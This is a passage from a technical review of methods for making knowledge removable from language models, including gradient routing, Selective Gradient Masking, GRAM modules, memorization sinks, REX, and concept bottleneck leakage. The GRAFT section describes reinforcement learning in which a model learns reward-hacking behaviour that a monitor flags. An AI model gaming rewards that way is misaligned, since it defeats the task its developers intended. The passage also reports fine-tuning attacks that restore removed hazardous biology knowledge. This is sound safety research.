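A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The increase was larger on virology only after further training, with 32 steps on ordinary text and then 20 on two virology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

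Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation hardly changed the virology figure, which was still 0.17, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens. However, retraining on two examples is a weak test of whether the knowledge is gone.

### Absorption

If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual. Routing may handle such documents better, because an assigned component tends to take up related material that nobody labelled, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

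They suggest that the labelled examples first create useful features in the component. Because the component stays active on all text, these features also reduce the error on related unlabelled examples. The smaller error produces a smaller gradient, so the rest of the network learns less of the same material. Similarly, with $a$ and $b$ above, one part's contribution reduced what the other had to learn. This effect can't occur in DEMix, because the forget expert is switched off for unlabelled examples.

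In the story experiment, the model might simply have become bad at producing words such as "tree", because negative learning rates push the original neurons away from them. Cloud and colleagues checked this by comparing the model with a filtered model, which had never trained on the forget stories. After deletion, the routed model was worse than the filtered model on the forget-story tokens they had not routed, and better on the routed ones. Suppressing those words alone would produce the opposite pattern, but the researchers describe these measurements as preliminary.

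Shilov and colleagues took a small model trained with labelled forget data, gave it new examples without any masks, and measured the size of each example's gradient on each set of parameters, relative to the size of the parameters. Forget examples mostly affected the parameters reserved for them, as absorption predicts. But on the retain parameters, retain examples produced only slightly larger gradients than forget examples did, so gradient size can't be the whole explanation. Roland and colleagues, whose separate modules also rely on gradient routing, likewise removed capabilities far better than filtering did when some labels were missing.

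### Masking parameters instead of activations

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published an improved form of routing, Selective Gradient Masking. The designer reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget data. All the other parameters are for retain data. Training then treats three classes of text differently:

| Text | Active in the forward pass | Parameters it updates |
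|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network | Forget parameters only |
| Confidently labelled as retain data | Retain parameters only | Retain parameters only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

Training on retain text with the forget parameters switched off prepares the model for their removal. The unlabelled class is usually by far the largest, and absorption has to happen when the model trains on it.

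The main change is where the mask applies. An MLP computes $h=f(W_1x)$ and then $y=W_2h$. Cloud and colleagues' version blocks the gradient at the activations $h$, which causes two problems. Forget data still change $W_2$, because the gradient for $W_2$ depends on $h$ and the gradient at $y$, and the mask affects neither. Earlier layers also train on a distorted gradient, because it lacks the blocked neurons' contribution.

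Selective Gradient Masking computes every gradient in full, then discards the updates to protected entries of $W_1$ and $W_2$, so earlier layers receive the correct signal and forget data can't change the protected weights. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, the older version finished training at roughly the level a filtered model reached after 20% of its training.

### Measuring what leaks out

Even if the masks work perfectly on labelled data, unlabelled forget data can change any parameter. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data.

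They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to learn how much Spanish text leads to a given loss. For a masked model after deletion, they could then look up the equivalent amount:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw}}$$

One masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total. After deletion it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, so its leakage was about 0.007 (965,000 divided by 144 million). Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

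At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was consistently higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters. This is encouraging for larger models, but the bigger models also trained on more text, and their reserved part stayed at one head and 64 neurons per layer, so it made up a smaller share of the network.

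The task was also favourable because Spanish, like Arabic in Command A+, is easy to distinguish from English, and because the unlabelled stories were a random sample of the Spanish ones. A real classifier would tend to miss unusual documents, which may resemble the labelled ones less.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The forget data were the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled as biology, 3.7% of the text. They added no artificial labelling errors, but plenty of biology appears in articles about other subjects. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

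They compared the result with training on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The compute penalty in the table is the share of its training that an unfiltered model could skip and still match the listed model's loss. A negative penalty means the listed model did better than the unfiltered one. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed to relearn the subject to the unfiltered model's level.

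| Method | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 38% | about 6% | 92 million |

Masking had a penalty of 99% on biology, compared with 95% and 96% for the filters. It removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they trained on more general articles in place of the missing ones, while the masked model spent part of its training on biology it later lost.

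Relearning the unwanted subject took more data after masking than after RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by corrupting its internal representations of that subject. The RMU model recovered after training on only 13 million tokens. The masked model needed seven times as many, the same as the model trained on strictly filtered data.

Part of that advantage could exist because the masked model was a little worse overall. To check, the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was about equal to the masked model's, and repeated the test. Masking then took about as long to undo as weak filtering. The masked model also recovered faster than the weakly filtered one at first, which suggests that some of its loss of biology knowledge was superficial.

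Selective Gradient Masking works less well for offering two versions of a model, one with biology and one without. Under the settings in the table, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Relaxing the masks and reserving more neurons reduced this to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was then 88%, lower than for either filter. The version for vetted users was better, but biology was removed less thoroughly from the version for everyone else.

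### Whether better filters would do

The main argument for routing over filtering is that labels are imperfect. When Shilov and colleagues varied label quality in the bilingual task, filtering removed Spanish as well as masking did only if it caught every Spanish story. They also cite evidence that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, a larger model needs a more accurate filter for the same protection.

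Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more optimistic about filters. They compared removing individual medical tokens with removing whole documents. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had a loss on medical text that an unfiltered model could match with about 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as models grew. Labeling errors weakened the filter, but a poor classifier could still be highly effective if it also removed borderline text and the model had enough training compute.

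Shilov and colleagues' filters removed whole articles, so masking has beaten only the weaker kind of filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that training the model to do badly on some of the removed documents can also strengthen filtering. At a billion parameters, relearning then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Whatever the quality of the labels, routing has the advantage over filtering that the designer can wait until after training to decide what to remove. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* lists 16 categories of dangerous knowledge. Offering every combination of them by filtering would take 65,536 training runs. But a commenter on the post expects leading companies to choose based on performance, and filtering usually performs better.

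### What a mask cannot assign

A gradient mask determines which data train a component but not which algorithm the component learns, so an auditor would still have to work out how the chosen neurons represent a cell or a gene. The designer also needs some labels at the start, and the knowledge has to be divisible into pieces that somebody can label.

Routing also has to start early, because a mask controls where new knowledge goes but does not move knowledge the model already has. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which adapts masking to trained mixture-of-experts models, relies on the old knowledge decaying while the original experts continue to train on general text.

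Gradient routing has many settings to tune, including which tokens to route, how many neurons to reserve and how much to slow learning in the others. Cloud and colleagues warn that this much tuning might be impractical in larger models. Shilov and colleagues measured loss because their models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Roland and colleagues later scaled gradient routing to 5 billion parameters, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied it to reinforcement learning. Whatever the model's size, neither masking nor filtering can withhold information that a user pastes into the prompt.

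Dangerous knowledge is also not always distinct from general knowledge. Much of what a person needs to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cautions that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

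## Removable modules in larger models and in reinforcement learning

Shilov and colleagues gave a 254-million-parameter model one removable part for biology. A company might want several such parts in a much larger model, to offer virology knowledge to one customer and cybersecurity knowledge to another. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, from the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, tried this with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had roughly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data.

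### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM adds a small group of extra MLP neurons to every layer for each subject. The ordinary MLP, or core, is always on. A layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. There is no router. The label on each batch of text determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses among them afterwards.

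On a batch about virology, the core and the virology module predict together. The module learns from every such batch, but the rest of the network, including the attention heads, learns from only some. Roland and colleagues froze the rest of the network on 70% of these batches in their smallest model and on half in their main experiment on real text.

More freezing gives better separation but a weaker model. A compute ratio of 1 means that a model performs as well as an ordinary model of the same size trained on everything. In the smallest model, when the general weights never learned from the special subjects, the ratio was 0.69 on removed subjects and 0.88 on retained ones. When the general weights always learned from them, the ratios were 0.89 and 1.04.

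On some batches of general text, the training program also switches on a random module, which then learns from that text. Without this step, the modules are never trained on general text, and switching one on later interferes with the core. Without it, the ratio on general text was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on. Switching on a random module for about half of the general batches brought both figures to about 0.93. Doing so for every general batch made the core dependent on a module, and the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79.

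### Forty-eight story topics

The first experiment used 2 million children's stories labelled with 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model with modules for the first four topics in alphabetical order, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. They used the other 44 topics as general data.

The researchers compared GRAM with data filtering, which required five separate models, one trained only on the general stories and four trained on those stories plus one topic each. They also compared it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), in which the developer trains a model on general data, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each topic. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 1,600 by 6,400 weight matrix, thin matrices of 1,600 by 128 and 128 by 6,400 together hold a tenth as many numbers.

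They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that takes a model trained on everything and trains it further to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. They then tried to restore the removed topics by briefly fine-tuning each model on 128 stories per topic. The table shows compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
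| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is close to that of the filtered models, which scored 0.78 without ever seeing those topics. Most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it can learn from other stories. One test story begins with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound. In GRAM's continuation, Samuel met a small glowing alien when the alien module was on and found tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

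DEMix did badly because it has no shared core MLP, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own small share of the stories. MaxEnt removed the least, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it had removed.

The separation held when Roland and colleagues increased the number of special topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the training text at a fifth. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and about 0.9 on retained topics. On removed topics it ranged from 0.65 to 0.74, rising slightly as each topic's share of the text shrank.

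### Four specialist subjects

The second experiment used 800-million-parameter models and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general data included papers from other fields in the same format, so that a module couldn't appear to have learned a subject when it had learned only the format of scientific papers.

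GRAM and LoRA came close to data filtering on general, retained and removed text. With its module on, GRAM had a ratio of about 0.98 on virology, and LoRA had about 0.95. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject again reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning, while GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted it about equally well. Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited adversary, since even a filtered model can partly learn a missing subject from enough new data.

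Filtering needed five full training runs to produce the five versions tested, while GRAM needed one. This reduction in training runs would grow with the number of versions. LoRA offers the same reduction, so it isn't a reason to prefer GRAM over LoRA. In a comparison of 100-million-parameter models, it also made little difference whether the removable parts were extra neurons or thin matrices. The results depended more on whether the model learned the special subjects throughout training or in a separate phase at the end.

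The first of GRAM's two advantages over LoRA was in combining subjects. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on together. LoRA got worse in every category when the researchers added all its adapters together. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each, but the reported comparison covers only virology alone and all four subjects together.

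GRAM's other advantage appeared when half of the training data had no labels. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained the whole network on it, while filtering and LoRA treated this text as general data. In 400-million-parameter models, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

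Roland and colleagues attribute this result to absorption but did not test that explanation. They also had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size to make GRAM work well with unlabelled data. The labels were missing at random, as in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual test. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues caution that these are two isolated experiments and that the advantages over LoRA may not hold in general.

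### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, increasing the training text from about 1 billion to 100 billion tokens as the models grew. They kept the special subjects at 1% of the amount of general text and measured the version that retained only virology. At every size, GRAM and LoRA stayed close to a filtered model on general and removed text. For all three methods, the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge and so are affected more when it is missing.

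Each ratio compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects. A falling ratio therefore doesn't show that a large model is too weak in those subjects to be dangerous. The model's designers would need to test that directly.

The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because of the test's design. The attacker always had half a million tokens, which were a much smaller share of a large model's training data than of a small model's.

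GRAM's score on virology, the retained subject, is misleading at 5 billion parameters. It jumped above the trend because Roland and colleagues had changed how the training program combined gradients. In the smaller models, the program had mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates, which weakened what the modules learned. Roland and colleagues had compensated by showing the models the special subjects three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the mixing but kept the extra repetition. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, fixing the mixing raised the ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged. The evidence that removal works at larger sizes is therefore more consistent than the evidence about how well the modules learn.

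Nobody has yet reported training a GRAM model further to follow requests as a chatbot does. This instruction-tuning could strengthen or weaken the separation. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

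### Separate neurons for separate documents

A module for each subject is too coarse for some purposes. A publisher may want one book removed, or a person a single page, but a model can't have a full module for each of millions of documents. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) addressed the related problem of models memorising passages that appear many times in their training data.

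The first attempt used strict gradient masking. Repeated passages could update only the memorisation neurons, and all other text could update only the general neurons. The model got worse at general text because the general neurons could not learn anything from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorisation neurons made it worse still, because they had been active during training and the general neurons had adapted to them, much as GRAM's core did when a module was always on.

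Ghosal and colleagues' alternative lets all text update a set of shared neurons and adds a pool of "sink" neurons. An identifier for each passage determines which sinks are on, so the same ones are on every time the passage appears. The shared neurons can start to memorise the passage too, but training on other text keeps overwriting what they learned. The passage's sinks are on less often for other text, so they retain more of what they learned from the passage. Once the sinks predict the passage well, the shared neurons have little left to learn from it, much as in absorption.

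They tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With the sinks off, the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones was at least 50% smaller than after ordinary training. The models did about as well on new stories as ordinarily trained models, so they still benefited from the repetition. But some memorisation remained, and the method depends on recognising repeated passages reliably. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but much less well at 50%.

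Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, used sinks to make individual sources removable from models they call NULLs. They trained a 1-billion-parameter NULL on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article's title seeded a random choice of 100 sinks.

So each article has its own combination of neurons but shares every neuron in it with other articles. Two articles share an average of $100\times100/8000=1.25$ sinks per layer, and about 75,000 articles use each sink. This sharing lets the model give millions of articles different combinations without growing in proportion to the number of articles.

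To test removal, the researchers scored the model on fill-in-the-blank questions by dividing the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. They then replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. The score mostly fell to near zero for facts found only in the first article, but hardly changed for facts that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the articles. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

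Another experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. Given the first book's opening words, the model referred to Hogwarts when the books' sinks were on and wrote about a city council when they were off. Fine-tuning on part of the books reversed ordinary unlearning within 10 steps, but the NULLs model took about as long to relearn the books as a model that had never seen them took to learn them. On four general benchmarks, the NULLs model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model, a difference well within the margin of error.

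To use the information a model has stored about an article, a system has to switch on the right sinks, and in these tests the researchers supplied the title. Switching sinks off leaves the information in the weights, so anyone who has the weights and the title could switch them on again. A developer can erase the sinks permanently, but erasing one article removes 1.25% of the pool. Because each article's sinks are chosen at random, erasing 100 articles would leave only about 28% of the pool ($0.9875^{100}$), which would damage the stored information about all the others. The developer also has to define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test how later training would affect the separation.

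### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM and NULLs require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. In each layer, the researchers found the eight experts that the router chose most often for hazardous text relative to general text. They copied these experts to create new, removable ones and weakened the originals by scaling down their output. During further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts, and general text updated only the old ones, with the new ones turned off. Two extra loss terms pushed the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.

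In Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the new experts lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, from 83.2% to 62.9%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore applied RMU, the unlearning method that corrupts a model's internal representations, to the remaining model, which lowered the score to 32.4%. The score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health. Putting the new experts back raised the WMDP-Bio score to 80.8%, so a developer could still offer a version with nearly all of the original knowledge.

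Gradient masking alone lowered the biology score somewhat less than the full method did. In a second model, Intern-S2, the original score was 83.4%. After deletion but before the cleanup, it was 68.4% with masking alone and 64.3% with the full method, which also switched the new experts off for general text and used the two extra loss terms.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out life-science material. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for Qwen3.5.

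| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% |

REX worked best when the new experts were present during fine-tuning, because they absorbed much of the returning knowledge and the developer could then delete them. But the public version doesn't include those experts, and judging by the third row, ordinary fine-tuning could bring back much of what the developer removed. Even when the experts were deleted after fine-tuning, the score for Intern-S2 rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. REX is therefore better suited to a company that does all the fine-tuning itself than to one that releases its weights.

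### Isolating unwanted behaviour

Reinforcement learning can teach a model behaviour that earns a high reward but defeats the purpose of the task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) tries to confine such behaviour to a removable part. The method, GRAFT, freezes a trained model and adds two adapters made of extra neurons, one of them removable. When an automatic monitor flags an attempt at the task, only the removable adapter learns from it. Both adapters learn from all other attempts. The developer deletes the removable adapter after training.

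The researchers used GRAFT in reinforcement learning on models with 135 million and 8 billion parameters. With both adapters on, the 8-billion-parameter model showed the unwanted behaviour in up to 38% of its attempts. After one adapter was deleted, it showed the behaviour in almost none, and it was about 16 percentage points better at the intended task than before training. When the researchers instead trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still showed the unwanted behaviour in about 22% of attempts, so removing it required the routing.

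They also tried the method in supervised fine-tuning, where a 32-billion-parameter model learned from recorded examples. When a prompt explicitly asked for the unwanted behaviour, the model never produced it, while a version trained without routing did so in about 80% of tasks. With ordinary prompts, both versions rarely misbehaved, and the version without routing solved more tasks. They ran each method only once in this experiment.

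Deleting the adapter can also remove something useful, since it learns from good attempts as well as flagged ones. In the smaller models, GRAFT often did worse at the intended task than penalising flagged attempts did. In some settings the model produced only unwanted behaviour during training, so it had no good attempts to learn from. The evidence for absorption was also weak, because gradient sizes in exploratory tests did not separate the two adapters as clearly as they had in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. The reinforcement learning tasks all ended after a single response, so it isn't yet known whether the method would work for agents that learn over many steps.

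## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

Gradient masks do not specify what a component computes. A designer can control this more directly by giving the component its own loss, which penalises outputs that differ from labelled values.

Strubell and colleagues (2018), in *Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention for Semantic Role Labeling*, did this with a single attention head. Their network had to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. They trained one head to attend from each word to its syntactic parent, the word it depends on grammatically. In "The dog chased cats", the parent of "dog" is "chased". If $A[t,q]$ is the head's attention from word $t$ to word $q$, they treated it as a probability:

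$$P(q \text{ is the parent of } t)=A[t,q]$$

The extra loss raises this probability for the true parent and is not applied to the layer's other heads. *Syntax Helps ELMo Understand Semantics* (2018), a follow-up, explains that the later layers learned to use the correct parents because this head supplied them during training. A user with a more accurate parser can therefore replace the head's output with the parser's, without retraining the network.

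### Predicting concepts before the answer

Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to a whole layer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used them to grade arthritis in knee x-rays. Their network first estimates ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then computes the grade from those ten numbers alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

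Here $g$ turns the image $x$ into concepts and $f$ turns the concepts into a grade. A concept loss $L_C$ compares $\hat c$ with the radiologists' labels, and a task loss $L_Y$ compares $\hat y$ with the correct grade. Koh and colleagues trained the two functions in three ways:

- In independent training, $g$ learns from images and concept labels, while $f$ learns from the true concepts and never encounters $g$'s mistakes.
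- In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from $g$'s predictions.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising $L_Y+\lambda L_C$. With $\lambda=0$ this is an ordinary network, and nothing ties a unit to its name.

A person can change the prediction by correcting a concept. Suppose the grade is $0.5+1.5\times\text{spur}+1.0\times\text{narrowing}$, and the model estimates 0.8 for the spur and 0.6 for the narrowing, giving a grade of 2.3. If a radiologist recognises the "spur" as a flaw in the image and sets it to 0, the grade falls to 1.1. Such a correction also tests whether the concept has its assigned function, much as an interchange intervention does. A network that predicted the concepts alongside the grade would fail this test because the grade would not depend on them.

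Koh and colleagues also trained models to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error on a four-level arthritis scale and the percentage of mistakes on birds. They used linear probes to read the attributes from the standard network.

| Training | Arthritis error | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
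| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Joint training lost the least accuracy on birds, with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01.

Correcting the concepts that a bottleneck model predicts can more than make up for such a loss of accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) used generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depended on their body parts through a known rule. With the right seven concepts, a bottleneck model classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. Perfect corrections raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 92.0%.

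In a second task, the models checked completed Sudoku boards and passed doubtful ones to a person. The bottleneck model had 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. When the researchers required 99% accuracy on the boards a model judged itself, the bottleneck model could judge about 80% of all boards, and an ordinary network about 3%. The concept labels probably helped by splitting the task into easier pieces.

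### Why accurate concepts are not enough

The concept loss trains a unit to encode the named concept, but it doesn't stop the unit from encoding other information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) examined which parts of an image influenced each concept and found that a unit can predict its concept accurately while relying on irrelevant features.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, constructed an extreme case of leakage. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a second network to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Half the digits were odd, so the second network should have been right 50% of the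 time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The extra information leaks through because the scores are continuous. Suppose the "is a 4" score is 0.02 for a 9 and 0.0001 for a 0. Both values round to "no", but the second network can use the difference between them to work out which digit is odd. In the experiment, both scores closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. The first network had not been trained to encode parity, since it had finished training before the second one started. Even concepts defined by random boundaries leaked information in this way, and using more of them increased the leakage.

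Joint training gives a model another incentive to leak information. In another experiment, the label was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only the first two. The signs of those two determine the label only when they match. Each model's score was how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. A network given the two true signs scored 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third number.

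### Measuring the leak

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate information about the answer from information about other concepts. Their formulas use entropy, $H(y)$, which measures the uncertainty about $y$, and mutual information, $I(a,y)$, which measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once $a$ is known. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept $\hat c_i$ carries about the label, compared with the true concept $c_i$:

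$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

If the label has 1 bit of entropy, the true concept carries 0.2 bits about it and the predicted one carries 0.3, the leakage is 0.1. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. Parisini and colleagues first scale the mutual information to a value $R$, which is 0 for unrelated concepts and 1 for identical ones, and then compare the predicted pair with the true pair:

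$$R(a,b)=\frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}},\qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ R(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-R(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead take all the concepts together and measure

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Leakage is how much the predicted concepts reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts. In the parity example, the true concepts leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. A predictor that is right 69% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked. In practice, these quantities have to be estimated. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their losses. With small datasets, this sometimes gave a negative estimate, though leakage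 can't be negative in theory.

Ordinary accuracy scores can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple 3D scenes that predicted both the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model matched a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 points short of it. The second model was trained with a weaker concept loss, and its label predictor depended on the leaked information.

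They identified four causes of leakage: a weak concept loss, units that could hold more information than the concept needed, a concept list that lacked important concepts, and a label predictor that was too simple for the true rule. Strengthening the concept loss reduced leakage only until it levelled off above zero. With a still stronger loss, the models learned the task less well.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured both kinds of leakage in four architectures trained on the robots, this time with an imperfect list of concepts. They ran this comparison once.

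| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model's near-zero score is misleading because the model predicts the robot's type from the image, not from its concepts, until somebody corrects a concept. The concept scores therefore carry little extra information, but they don't explain the prediction. After a correction, the model predicts from the concepts instead. With the right concept list, perfect corrections to at most one concept per robot lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%.

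Skirzyński and colleagues also tested for leakage by "correcting" models with their own answers, for example by replacing a score of 0.8 with the value for "present", which leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged. With the right concepts, this did not affect the standard model, but the concept-embedding model lost 16 points on those robots. Some of that loss could come from discarding real uncertainty about a concept.

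Replacing a model's predicted concepts with their true values can also make it less accurate, especially when software supplied the concept labels for training. In a single run on 25 bird species, correcting every concept reduced the accuracy of a model trained on automatic labels from 84.8% to 44.5%. A model trained on human labels improved from 39.6% to 70.6%.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data with deliberately uninformative concepts. Unrounded scores still gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected for such concepts. Parisini and colleagues also measured almost no leakage in independently trained models with rounded concepts. But rounding only limits how much information each concept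 can carry, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about simple images.

Another option is a side channel, a set of extra unlabelled units that can carry information the listed concepts leave out. In the three-number experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues added one such unit for the missing concept. The unit did not reliably represent that concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two labelled ones. A large side channel can also let the model bypass the concepts altogether.

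Concept embeddings replace each single score with a list of numbers. For concept $i$, the network computes one vector for "present", $v_i^+$, and one for "absent", $v_i^-$, and mixes them according to the concept's estimated probability $p_i$:

$$v_i=p_i v_i^+ +(1-p_i)v_i^-$$

A correction sets $p_i$ to 1 or 0. Both vectors depend on the image, so they can carry much more information than the concept itself. These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks, but Parisini and colleagues attribute this largely to leakage. They point out that removing up to 90% of the bird concepts hardly changes such a model's accuracy, which suggests that it doesn't identify birds mainly by the listed concepts.

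Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise the extra information directly. Their loss compares each unit's value $z_j$ with the value that one could predict from the true concept alone. For a yes-or-no concept, that target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so the added penalty is

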